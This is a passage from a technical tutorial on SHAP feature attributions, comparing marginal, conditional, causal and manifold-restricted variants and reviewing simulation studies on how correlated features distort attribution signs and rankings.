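In regions without data, a linear model extends its line, while a tree still returns the value of one of its leaves, which is an average over training rows that may be far away. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and a tree splits once, at $x_1=0$. The point $(1,-2)$ lands in the leaf for rows in which both features are positive. A split at $x_2=0$ would fit the data equally well but put the same point in the leaf for rows in which both are negative.

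*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later revised with Zhou) examined how a random forest predicts for feature combinations absent from its training data. The paper simulated 200 rows in which the outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there were data, the forest's output depended almost entirely on $x_1$, as it should. In the empty corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, it also depended on $x_2$. Each leaf covering this corner extends to the nearest training rows, where the two features are either both low or both high. The forest's prediction in the corner mixed averages from both groups of rows, so $x_2$ appeared to matter.

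By contrast, when Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, the networks' outputs varied much more in the empty corners than among the data.

In a larger simulation with 2,000 rows, Hooker and Mentch used a linear outcome with ten features, of which only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated. They ranked the features by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time. At a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above three other features with the same coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order. When the correlation was weak, larger samples removed the error. Hooker and Mentch did not test SHAP, but shuffling a feature produces the same kind of mixed rows as SHAP does. They point out that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling causes it to be evaluated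 on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose methods that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Sarpong and Commey point out that extrapolation can also affect tests of explanations. When a test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, the prediction may change a lot because the model behaves erratically on unrealistic inputs. This applies to some of the benchmarks that Lundberg and colleagues used to support Tree SHAP, because those benchmarks replaced features with values from random rows.

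A misplaced leaf value can blur a direction, but can trees actually reverse one, as $3x_1-x_2$ does? A single tree can't if the features are identical and the outcome rises steadily with them, because every split sends the higher rows to leaves with higher averages. Boosted trees can, because each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and take three values, low, medium and high, equally often. The outcomes are 0, 8 and 12, and each tree makes the single split that reduces the remaining error most:

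| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Outcome | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 10 | −1 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| High | 12 | 10 | +2 | −0.5 | 11.5 |

Tree 1 separates the low rows from the rest, and Tree 2 separates the high rows. Together they predict −1 for the low rows, which is too low, so Tree 3 separates the low rows again, this time with an output that steps down from the low rows to the rest.

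Any of these splits could use either feature. If each tree is given a random subset of the features, a common setting, Trees 1 and 2 may split on $x_1$ and Tree 3 on $x_2$. In this model, increasing $x_2$ can only lower the output. Its SHAP value is +1 in the low rows and −0.5 in the others, so its dependence plot falls, even though the outcome rises with $x_2$ in the data. Path-dependent Tree SHAP gives the same values, because each tree uses only one feature. If Tree 3 had split on $x_1$ instead, the predictions for these rows would be the same, but $x_2$ would have a SHAP value of zero.

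### Trained models that agree on the data

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested how much this matters for models that people might really train. They simulated 25,000 rows with two nearly interchangeable features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an unrelated third one, $x_3$. The outcome was $3x_2x_3$ plus a little noise, so the true function did not involve $x_1$. They fitted one model with XGBoost and one with another gradient-boosting program. Both models were accurate, with relative errors of about 4% and 6%, but the XGBoost model barely used $x_1$ and the other used it heavily. The SHAP values of $x_1$ typically differed between the models by about 0.18, twice as much as the predictions did.

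The SHAP values depended on noise in the data as well as on the choice of program. Five XGBoost models, trained with identical settings on datasets that differed only in a tiny amount of noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$, all had relative errors of about 4% to 5%. The model trained without this noise gave the two features similar SHAP values, while the one trained with the most noise gave $x_1$ values near zero.

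When Miroshnikov and colleagues treated $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single feature, with both values known or both unknown, the difference between the first two models' attributions to the pair fell to about 0.05. This follows from the equations for the two-feature case, in which the data determine the pair's total credit but not how it is divided. However, grouping doesn't give a direction for $x_1$ or $x_2$ separately. These experiments compared the sizes of SHAP values and did not count how often the signs reversed.

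Outside simulations, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best-performing models on each of 81 datasets and found that their SHAP importance rankings could differ. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained models on the same data with different random seeds. On the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the SHAP rankings more than drawing a new background sample did, but on the larger datasets it changed them less.

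### The choice of background sample

The background sample determines the mixed points at which the program evaluates the model, so changing the sample can change the SHAP values even if the model stays the same. For $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a background where both features average 0 gives each feature a SHAP value of +1, and a background where both average 2 gives each −1.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a similar example, a model that adds up four features with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background row of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against random values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The paper describes the second set as less intuitive and a poor reflection of the model. But the negative values only mean that all four features are below the background average, and the slopes of the dependence plots are the same with either background.

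In a model with interactions, even the slope can reverse. Take the model $x_1x_2$ and two people who both have $x_2=1$, one with $x_1=0$ and one with $x_1=1$. The model's output rises from 0 to 1 between them. If $x_2$ has a background average of $\mu_2$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ changes by

$$\tfrac12(x_2+\mu_2).$$

The SHAP value of $x_1$ rises by ½ if the background average of $x_2$ is 0, but falls by 1 if that average is −3. It falls because half of the weight in the Shapley formula goes to the case in which $x_2$ is unknown, and raising $x_1$ lowers the output when $x_2$ is −3. With this second background, the dots for these two people would slope downward, although their predictions go up. This reversal doesn't require the features to be correlated.

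*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to suit the question. In its example, a feature seems to protect an applicant against rejection when the background is the whole training set. A rejected applicant may care more about how they compare with similar cases that the model would accept, so the background can consist of those cases instead.

A small random background sample adds noise to SHAP values, even when it is drawn from a suitable population. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which used intensive-care records, increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values by about 91% for systolic blood pressure and about 93% for age.

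Hwang and colleagues kept a neural network fixed and explained its predictions on a large credit dataset five times, each time with 100 new background rows. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of the runs. The SHAP values changed little, but several features had such similar values that small changes reordered them. A value close to zero could change sign just as easily, although Hwang and colleagues measured rankings, not signs. Some of the variation may also have come from other random steps in the program.

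Replacing the background with a few cluster averages made the SHAP values much more consistent across repeated runs. On the credit data, however, these values were about three to eight times as far from those for the full training set as the values from random samples were. Hwang and colleagues note that a condensed background defines a different SHAP value, so this gap isn't simply an error.

A larger background reduces sampling noise but doesn't make the mixed points more realistic. For $3x_1-x_2$, the SHAP value of $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ approaches −1 as the program uses more background rows.

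### The reply: true to the model

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues defend marginal SHAP as the right choice when the goal is to explain a particular model. On this view, the SHAP values in the opening example are correct. They differ between $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$ because $x_2$ lowers the output of the second function. Both functions fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is right, and it would be odd to blame SHAP for not settling the matter. Chen and colleagues accept that many models may represent the process behind the data equally well.

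A correct description of the fitted function can be useful even if the relevant points have never occurred, because they may occur later. For example, the two features could be credit scores from two agencies, one of which starts sending zeros by mistake. For a row that should be $(1,1)$, a zero for $x_1$ changes the prediction of $x_1+x_2$ from 2 to 1, and that of $3x_1-x_2$ from 2 to −1. The sizes of these errors, 1 and 3, are the SHAP values of $x_1$ in the two models.

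Chen and colleagues tested their view on loans from LendingClub, a lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and moved up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they ranked by marginal SHAP than by conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP was bound to do well on this test, because in a model that is linear in log-odds, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The test also changes one feature without adjusting the others, so its hypothetical applicants may be unrealistic too.

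Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also prefers marginal SHAP, because it counts only the direct paths from the inputs to the prediction and assumes nothing about how the inputs affect each other. He concedes that this method may require predictions for people who could not exist, such as a child under 16 with a driver's license. He regards this as a practical problem that people can often at least partly fix, since it is caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate badly.

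The opposing argument is that an accurate description of a model can still describe behavior that is irrelevant in practice. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always move together wherever people use the model, its output at $(1,-2)$ never affects anybody. Telling an applicant that a higher $x_2$ would hurt them is then misleading, because any real increase in $x_2$ comes with an equal increase in $x_1$ and raises the score. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes the related criticism that being true to the model means removing it from the setting where people use it, which reveals little about its effects on real populations.

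Much of this disagreement depends on whether one input can change without the other. If it can, because of a data error, a deliberate change or a new group of customers, the −1 for $x_2$ is a correct warning about this model. If it can't, the −1 reflects how the model happened to be fitted. The −1 isn't evidence in either case that $x_2$ lowers the outcome, which would require rows in which the two features differ. If the outcome follows one of the two functions without noise, a single row at $(1,0)$ would be enough to tell which, since the outcome there would be 1 under the first and 3 under the second.

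An analyst can also choose between the functions when fitting the model. Chen and colleagues point out that Elastic Net, a regression method that penalizes large coefficients, spreads credit among correlated features. It would select $x_1+x_2$ over $3x_1-x_2$, because the squares of the coefficients add up to 2 instead of 10. This makes the SHAP values more stable, but the penalty isn't evidence about the outcome.

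They also suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors. For two nearly identical features, these can be the average $m$ and the difference $d=x_1-x_2$. The two functions then become $2m$ and $2m+2d$. At $(1,1)$, $m$ gets a SHAP value of 2 in both, and $d$, which is zero in every row, gets 0. The disagreement about interactions also disappears, because $2x_1x_2$ becomes $2m^2-d^2/2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2$ becomes $2m^2+d^2/2$, and neither contains an interaction between $m$ and $d$. The explanations now agree, but they no longer give $x_2$ a direction of its own.

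## Two correlated inputs in a linear model: attributions that follow the correlation

Conditional SHAP avoids the unrealistic combinations from the last section. If two credit scores are equal in every row, conditioning on one being 1 means the other is 1 too, so the model's output at $(1,-2)$ never affects the attributions.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued for this version and developed ways to estimate it. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that an explanation shouldn't depend on a model's outputs in regions where it was never trained. Someone can change those outputs without affecting the model's accuracy, and so hide a bias from marginal SHAP.

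Conditional SHAP gives the same values to any two models that agree on the data, such as $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$. In the row $(1,1)$, knowing either feature gives the prediction of 2, so the feature that comes first gets 2 and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 1 in both models. However, conditional SHAP values depend on the correlation between the features as well as on the model.

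### Estimating the conditional averages

With 10 features, there are 1,022 combinations of known and unknown features that include at least one of each, and each combination needs its own conditional distribution. Few rows match the known values exactly, so most methods start with a statistical model of the features.

The simplest choice is a multivariate normal distribution. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation $r$, then among rows with a given $x_1$, $x_2$ has mean $rx_1$ and variance $1-r^2$. The software draws values of $x_2$ from that distribution, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. A Gaussian copula is more flexible because it first converts every feature to a normal scale, so only the dependence between features has to follow the normal pattern.

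Vine copulas build the joint distribution out of many two-feature pieces. The time for one draw grows with the square of the number of features. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, considers this practical for dozens of features but slow above about 100. Frye and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the first one's output from rows with some features masked, so a single model handles every set of features. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this second model is even harder to train than the original.

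An unsuitable model of how the features depend on each other biases the importance estimates. Gnasso simulated two features that depended on each other most strongly at low values, which a Gaussian copula can't represent. The estimated importance was too low by 0.11 for one feature and too high by 0.09 for the other, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in only 80% and 88% of runs.

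Conditional SHAP is meant to handle correlated features, but when the correlation is strong, the method understates the uncertainty of their estimated importance, even if the model of the features is right. With a correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals for the two correlated features contained the true importance in only 73% and 68% of runs, and larger samples didn't solve the problem. The estimates themselves do converge to the true values.

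### Credit for an unused feature, and a reversed sign

Even with a perfectly known distribution, conditional SHAP can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect in the model. Take the linear model $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with the standard normal features above. The average prediction is 0. If only $x_1$ is known, the expected value of $x_2$ is $rx_1$, so

$$v(\{1\})=(b_1+rb_2)\,x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=(b_2+rb_1)\,x_2.$$

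Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(b_1+rb_2)x_1+b_1(x_1-rx_2)\bigr]=b_1x_1+\tfrac r2\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

The marginal SHAP value would be just $b_1x_1$. The extra term contains the other feature's coefficient, and Rozenfeld calls it difficult to interpret. The form with two terms in square brackets is easier to read. The first term is the change in the expected prediction from knowing $x_1$ alone, including the change that comes through its correlation with $x_2$. The second is the effect of the part of $x_1$ that can't be predicted from $x_2$.

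Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ is their debt, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9. One lender's score is simply the income. Another lender's score is the income minus three times the debt. For an applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$:

| | Score = income | Score = income − 3 × debt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only income known | 1 | −1.7 |
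| Only debt known | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| Both known | 1 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP value of income | 0.55 | −0.8 |
| Conditional SHAP value of debt | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| Total interaction | −0.9 | 1.8 |

The first lender's model ignores debt, but debt's SHAP value is $0.45x_2$ in every row, so its dependence plot is a rising line without scatter. The plot looks like that of a feature with a simple positive effect, even though changing the debt would not change the score.

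In the second model, each unit of income raises the score by 1 if debt stays the same, yet income has a SHAP value of −0.8. A high income suggests a high debt, which lowers the expected score to −1.7. If the debt is already known, income adds only 0.1, and the SHAP value is the average of −1.7 and 0.1. The dependence plot for income also slopes downward, by about 0.76 on average for each unit of income.

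For this applicant, the SHAP value of income is $1-2r$, so the reversal occurs at any correlation $r$ above 0.5.

Among these applicants, people with higher incomes get lower scores on average because they have more debt. The minus sign reflects this association, but it is the wrong sign for the effect of income in the model.

### Interactions in an additive model

Neither lender's model contains an interaction, but conditional SHAP reports one in both. For the linear model, the total interaction is

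$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)=-r\,(b_2x_1+b_1x_2).$$

In the second model, learning the income alone lowers the expected score by 1.7, and learning the debt alone lowers it by 2.1. These changes add up to −3.8, but the actual score is only −2, because each feature gives most of the information in the other. The interaction of 1.8 corrects for this overlap.

With marginal SHAP, vertical scatter in a feature's dependence plot proves that the model isn't additive in that feature. This check doesn't work with conditional SHAP, because correlated inputs can produce scatter even in a linear model. In the second model, the conditional SHAP value of income is $-0.35x_1-0.45x_2$, so applicants with the same income but different debts get different values.

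In this example, coloring the dots by debt would help. Applicants with the same debt lie on a line, and the lines for different debts are parallel. For a product such as $x_1x_2$, the dots for each debt would form a curve, and the curves for different debts wouldn't be parallel. But the parallel lines depend on the linear model and the normally distributed features, so the check may fail for a tree ensemble.

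### Seeing a value and setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum base their defense of marginal SHAP on the difference between a model's inputs and the real attributes behind them. An applicant's real income and debt may influence each other, but the fields of the lender's form don't, so if a clerk types in a different income, the debt field stays the same. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_S=x_S)$ means setting the features in $S$ to the values $x_S$, as opposed to observing that they have those values. For the fields of the form,

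$$\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. Conditional SHAP uses what the analyst would expect after seeing a high income, and this expectation includes a high debt that typing in a number doesn't produce.

Rozenfeld goes further, arguing that with two features, conditional SHAP averages the attributions from two causal assumptions. If income drives debt, income should get credit for everything that follows from it, which is −1.7 in the second model, and debt gets the remaining −0.3. If debt drives income, debt gets −2.1 and income gets 0.1. Averaging gives the conditional SHAP values, −0.8 for income and −1.2 for debt, even if neither assumption is true. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation and shouldn't be used when features are correlated.

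This is a strong objection to using conditional SHAP to find causes. It is a weaker objection to using it to learn how informative each feature is about the prediction, because knowing that debt is high changes the score one should expect from the first lender, even though the model never uses debt. As Rozenfeld acknowledges, giving an unused feature a nonzero attribution doesn't violate the Shapley axioms, because they apply to the value function, not the model.

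Gnasso makes this reply with the model $f=2x_1+x_3$ and an unused feature, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.8. A feature's importance is the average reduction in squared error when it becomes known. The $2x_1$ term has a variance of 4. If $x_2$ becomes known before $x_1$, it explains $0.8^2$ of this variance, or 2.56. If it becomes known after $x_1$, it explains nothing. Its conditional importance is the average of the two, 1.28, and its marginal importance is 0.

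In 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows each, $x_2$ was significant every time with the conditional method and in 5% of the datasets with the marginal method, about the rate expected by chance. Gnasso argues that both results are right because the methods answer different questions, and doesn't regard either method as better in general.

The paper also describes conditional importance as a statement about the features the model uses internally, but its own example contradicts this. A significant conditional importance is evidence that a feature carries information about the output, not that the model uses the feature. It could help a regulator find out whether a lender's scores track an attribute that the lender left out. Because the measure can't be negative, it doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect.

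### Adding knowledge of causes

Two other versions require the analyst to state which features cause which. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction after setting the real attributes in $S$, not just the model's inputs. If income affects debt, setting a higher income also raises the expected debt, but setting a higher debt leaves income unchanged.

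Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in the same year. These keep the conditional value function but use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If income drives debt, for example, income always comes before debt.

The choice of causes matters a great deal for the applicant with $x_1=x_2=1$:

| Version | Score = income: income | Score = income: debt | Score = income − 3 × debt: income | Score = income − 3 × debt: debt |
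|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Causal, income drives debt | 1 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.65 |
| Causal, debt drives income | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −2.55 |
| Causal, only a common cause | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Asymmetric, income first | 1 | 0 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Asymmetric, debt first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.1 |

In the second model, the correct sign of income's value depends on whether income drives debt. If it does, one more unit of income raises debt by 0.9 and changes the score by $1-2.7=-1.7$, so the value is negative. If it doesn't, the same increase raises the score by 1, so the value is positive. We can't tell from the data which is the case, because the correlation is 0.9 either way.

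Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial causal order, so features with an unknown relationship can come in either order. Causal Shapley values also require the analyst to know whether two correlated features influence each other or share an unobserved cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses asymmetric values because doctors often don't know why a patient's genes, age and other characteristics are correlated.

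Their model predicts how long patients with colorectal cancer survive without a relapse. The data cover 845 patients, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that counted as one. The features are gene data, tumor stage, gender, age and which side of the colon the tumor is on. They assumed that genes affect tumor stage, and that both affect the outcome. With genes, stage and age, for example, three of the six possible orders put genes before stage. Only genes come before stage in one order (genes, stage, age), and both genes and age come before it in the other two (genes, age, stage; age, genes, stage), so the first case gets a weight of 1/3 and the second a weight of 2/3.

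van de Wiel and colleagues measured the model's performance with the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who will relapse first. Guessing gives 0.5. On 169 test patients, their random forest reached 0.754, and a version trained without the gene data still reached 0.731. That small drop suggests that the genes hardly matter, but tumor stage may simply have stood in for them. Conditional Shapley values divide the improvement over guessing as follows:

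| Feature | All orders allowed | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Gender, age and tumor site together | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The genes' share of the improvement rises from 51% to 68%. The model and the data are the same in both columns, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that genes affect stage. The assumption is plausible, but the gene data are mostly expression levels, which can also change as a disease progresses. Most of the increase goes to two summaries of the gene data, a molecular subtype and a prediction of the tumor stage from the genes, while the credit for the 500 individual expression levels rises only from 0.076 to 0.082.

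van de Wiel and colleagues warn against giving their values a causal interpretation without further assumptions. In a linear model with one gene and one measure of disease, the asymmetric value of the gene does equal its total effect in the sense of mediation analysis, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through another variable. With $G$ for the gene, $D$ for the disease and $\gamma$ for their correlation, the values are

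$$\phi_G=(b_1+\gamma b_2)\,G,\qquad \phi_D=b_2\,(D-\gamma G).$$

This makes sense only if the gene causes the disease. A gene that the model ignores ($b_1=0$) then gets credit by design for its effect through the disease. Restricting the orders would not change marginal SHAP values in this model, because a feature's contribution in an additive model is the same in every order.

### ManifoldShap: discarding unrealistic rows

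Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers behind the causal defense of marginal SHAP, later worked with Taufiq on a compromise. Their method, ManifoldShap, builds the same mixed rows as marginal SHAP but discards those outside a region $\mathcal Z$ that represents realistic data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

The region $\mathcal Z$ might contain every point where the estimated density of the data exceeds some threshold, or it might be the smallest area that holds 99.9% of the data. In practice, the analyst can also define the region by training a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. Changing the model outside $\mathcal Z$ then does not affect the SHAP values.

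An earlier attempt by Yeh and colleagues (2022) multiplied the model's output by the density of the data at each point, so that unrealistic rows had little influence. Taufiq and colleagues give an example where this fails, with two independent standard normal features and the model $f=e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains a factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$ that cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on $x_2$. The feature $x_1$ therefore gets zero attribution, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

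ManifoldShap keeps the model's output as it is, but it discards background rows, which brings back some of the correlation. Suppose the region for the two lenders includes applicants whose income and debt differ by at most 1, which is about 97% of them. When only the income of 1 is known, the method keeps background debts between 0 and 2, which average 0.72 instead of 0. In the first model, debt, which the model doesn't use, then gets 0.36. In the second, income gets about −0.45, which still has the wrong sign for the model.

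If the region allows differences of up to 2, it covers more than 99.99% of applicants. The average debt falls to 0.28, and income's SHAP value is +0.43. Both regions look like reasonable descriptions of the data, but the sign of the SHAP value depends on which one the analyst chooses.

Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region gives more protection from unrealistic rows but moves the values further from marginal SHAP. They prove that an unused feature gets zero if the region is a box, with a separate range for each feature. However, a box can't exclude unusual combinations such as a high income with very low debt.

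In their first test, two features had a correlation of 0.85 and the true function used only $x_1$. They then altered the model outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, so that it also depended heavily on $x_2$ there. For both versions, they counted in how many of 500 rows each method ranked $x_2$ first. With the original model, marginal SHAP never ranked $x_2$ first, while ManifoldShap did in 4% of rows and conditional SHAP in more than 30%. With the altered model, marginal SHAP ranked it first in more than half of the rows and ManifoldShap in about 10%.

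The second test used an attack that Slack and colleagues devised in 2020. The classifier bases its decisions on race alone for realistic rows, but on two invented features for unrealistic ones. Taufiq and colleagues also made the invented features correlate with race. On a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP both ranked an invented feature first more often than race. Marginal SHAP did so because of the classifier's outputs on unrealistic rows, and conditional SHAP did so because of the correlation. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most rows and never ranked an invented feature first. The results were similar for a dataset on crime in American communities.

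This second test favored ManifoldShap because the attack altered the model only outside the region that ManifoldShap used to discard rows. An analyst who didn't know the attacker's boundary would have to estimate it, and some altered outputs could remain. Both tests scored the top-ranked feature and the distance from marginal SHAP values of the unaltered model, so they didn't directly test how often the signs were right.

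### Corr-SHAP

*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) changes how the software estimates conditional SHAP. Its method, also called Corr-SHAP, assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. It replaces the unknown features with their expected values given the known ones, so it needs only one run of the model for each set of features. It also samples sets of strongly correlated features less often, then reweights the results to correct for this.

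Because of the reweighting, the sampling scheme affects the speed and noise of the estimate but not the values it approaches. Filling in expected values, however, can change the answer for any nonlinear model. For example, suppose $f=x_2^2$, the correlation is 0.9, and only $x_1=1$ is known. The expected value of $x_2$ is 0.9, so filling it in gives 0.81. The correct conditional average is 1, because it also includes the remaining variance of 0.19. A tree ensemble can have larger errors if a split lies near the expected value.

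El Hamdi and colleagues tested Corr-SHAP with XGBoost models on two medical datasets and two simulated ones. In the diabetes data, it gave more credit than the other methods to insulin and to a score for family history of the disease. In the first simulation, four features had correlations above 0.99 and the outcome depended only on the sign of the first. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly over all four, while Tree SHAP concentrated it on one of the first two. El Hamdi and colleagues count the even spread as a success because the four features carry nearly the same information. But three of the four attributions are misleading for someone who wants to know which feature determines the outcome.

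The second simulation suits the method better because the outcome depends on the sum of five correlated features, so spreading the attribution evenly among them matches their equal roles. The median ratio of Corr-SHAP's attributions to those of Kernel SHAP was 1.00 on all four datasets, and the ratio to Leverage SHAP, another sampling method, ranged from 0.54 to 0.89. These ratios are harder to interpret because they compare the sizes of attributions from different methods. El Hamdi and colleagues didn't compare their results with exact conditional SHAP values, which would have shown whether the estimates were accurate and had the right signs.

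## Simulations with a known answer: how often SHAP recovers it

In a simulation, researchers write the function that generates the outcomes, so they know the right answer. They generate data, fit a model, compute SHAP values and score them against that function. Depending on the study, they score the direction of each feature's effect, the shape of its curve, the ranking of the features or the interactions.

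A bad score can have three causes. The model may have learned the wrong function, the software may have estimated the SHAP values badly, or the exact SHAP values may measure something other than what the researchers count as the truth. Running SHAP on the true function can help tell these apart. Suppose the true function is $x_1+x_2$, where the two features are nearly identical, and the fitted model is $3x_1-x_2$. Marginal SHAP gives $x_2$ the wrong direction in the fitted model but the right one in the true function, so the error comes from the model. If the true function is instead the first lender's score, which ignores debt, conditional SHAP gives debt a rising curve even when run on the true function, so a better model would not help.

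### Direction

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* directly scores whether SHAP recovers the direction of feature effects. It first reviews 181 studies that used SHAP or LIME and finds that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One of those studies took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer.

Wang and his coauthors tested this practice on many simulated datasets, varying the correlations among features, the interactions and other properties. Their first score, direction alignment, measures whether changing a feature moves the true outcome in the direction the explanation implies. Their second, strength alignment, compares the explanation's ranking of the features with the true ranking.

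The explanations often looked accurate on average, but there was a long tail of much worse results. Good predictions were necessary for a good explanation but didn't guarantee one. Correlation among the features was the main cause of error, and other kinds of complexity had little practical effect. This fits the example of $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$, where we can't tell from the data which model is right. When SHAP gives the wrong direction in this test, it may therefore be correctly describing a model that learned the wrong function, but the direction is still wrong for anyone who uses SHAP to learn about customers.

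The same study found that when equally accurate models gave similar explanations, those explanations were more likely to be right, especially about the ranking of features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. Comparing explanations doesn't require knowing the truth, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. In the simulated subscription business described earlier, any accurate model would have learned that customers who report bugs renew more often, although reporting a bug had no effect. Wang and his coauthors recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

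The φ-table experiment also scored signs, but they were the signs of regression coefficients, not of SHAP values.

### The shape of the curve

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, scored whole curves. They generated outcomes from a standard test function,

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20\left(x_3-\tfrac12\right)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\varepsilon,$$

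which contains an interaction, a U-shaped effect and two straight lines. They added 5 or 25 features with no effect. All the features ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The noise $\varepsilon$ was so strong that even a perfect model could explain only about 20% of the variance.

The true effect of $x_4$, relative to its average, is $10(x_4-0.5)$. Spadaccini and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance between this effect and the marginal SHAP values of $x_4$, divided by the average squared size of the effect. A perfect curve scores 0 and a flat line scores 1. A line with half the correct slope scores 0.25, and one with the correct steepness but the opposite sign scores 4, so a wrong direction raises the score sharply.

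This test can separate the model's errors from SHAP's. The features $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ enter the true function additively, so marginal SHAP applied to that function would recover their curves, apart from small sampling errors in the averages. Almost any error in these three curves must therefore come from the fitted model.

Those errors differed a lot between models. Spadaccini and colleagues compared a random forest with HorseRule and their own RuleSHAP. The latter two models combine straight-line terms with yes-or-no rules taken from a forest, such as "$x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_3$ is above 0.8". They fitted each model to five datasets at each of six sample sizes, from 100 to 5,000 rows. All the models improved with more data, but the random forest's curves remained poor even in the larger samples. With few rows, RuleSHAP was best at recovering straight-line effects and ignoring irrelevant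 features, but it missed the U-shaped effect of $x_3$. HorseRule and the random forest recovered that effect better but also found effects for features that had none.

RuleSHAP also gives each SHAP value an uncertainty interval. It fits a Bayesian regression, which yields many plausible sets of coefficients, and computes SHAP values for each set. In another 100 datasets at each of three sample sizes, Spadaccini and colleagues counted how often each method's 95% interval excluded zero. RuleSHAP's intervals excluded zero least often for irrelevant features and most often for relevant ones. BART, a Bayesian tree ensemble, distinguished between the two least well.

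An interval that excludes zero doesn't show the direction of a U-shaped effect, because the SHAP value of $x_3$ can be clearly negative on both sides of 0.5.

The researchers also tried RuleSHAP on data from 10,000 people in HELIUS, a Dutch health study. They knew only a small part of the answer, because they had added four features of pure noise to the data. RuleSHAP gave all four noise features values near zero, and none was significant.

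A curve can also look wrong because of the background sample. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) shows this with two features that range from −1 to 1. The researchers trained one model on data in which the features were independent and another on data in which they were correlated. The SHAP values were smaller for the correlated data because of the background sample, not because the second model had learned weaker effects. When the researchers kept the second model but took the background from the independent data, the SHAP values looked essentially the same as the first model's.

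### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence plots and marginal SHAP both run the model on combinations that may never occur. Accumulated local effects plots, or ALE plots, which Apley and Zhu introduced in a 2016 preprint, also show one curve per feature but stay close to the data. For an applicant's income, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of incomes into narrow intervals.
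2. For each applicant in an interval, leave the debt as it is and run the model twice, with income at the top and at the bottom of the interval.
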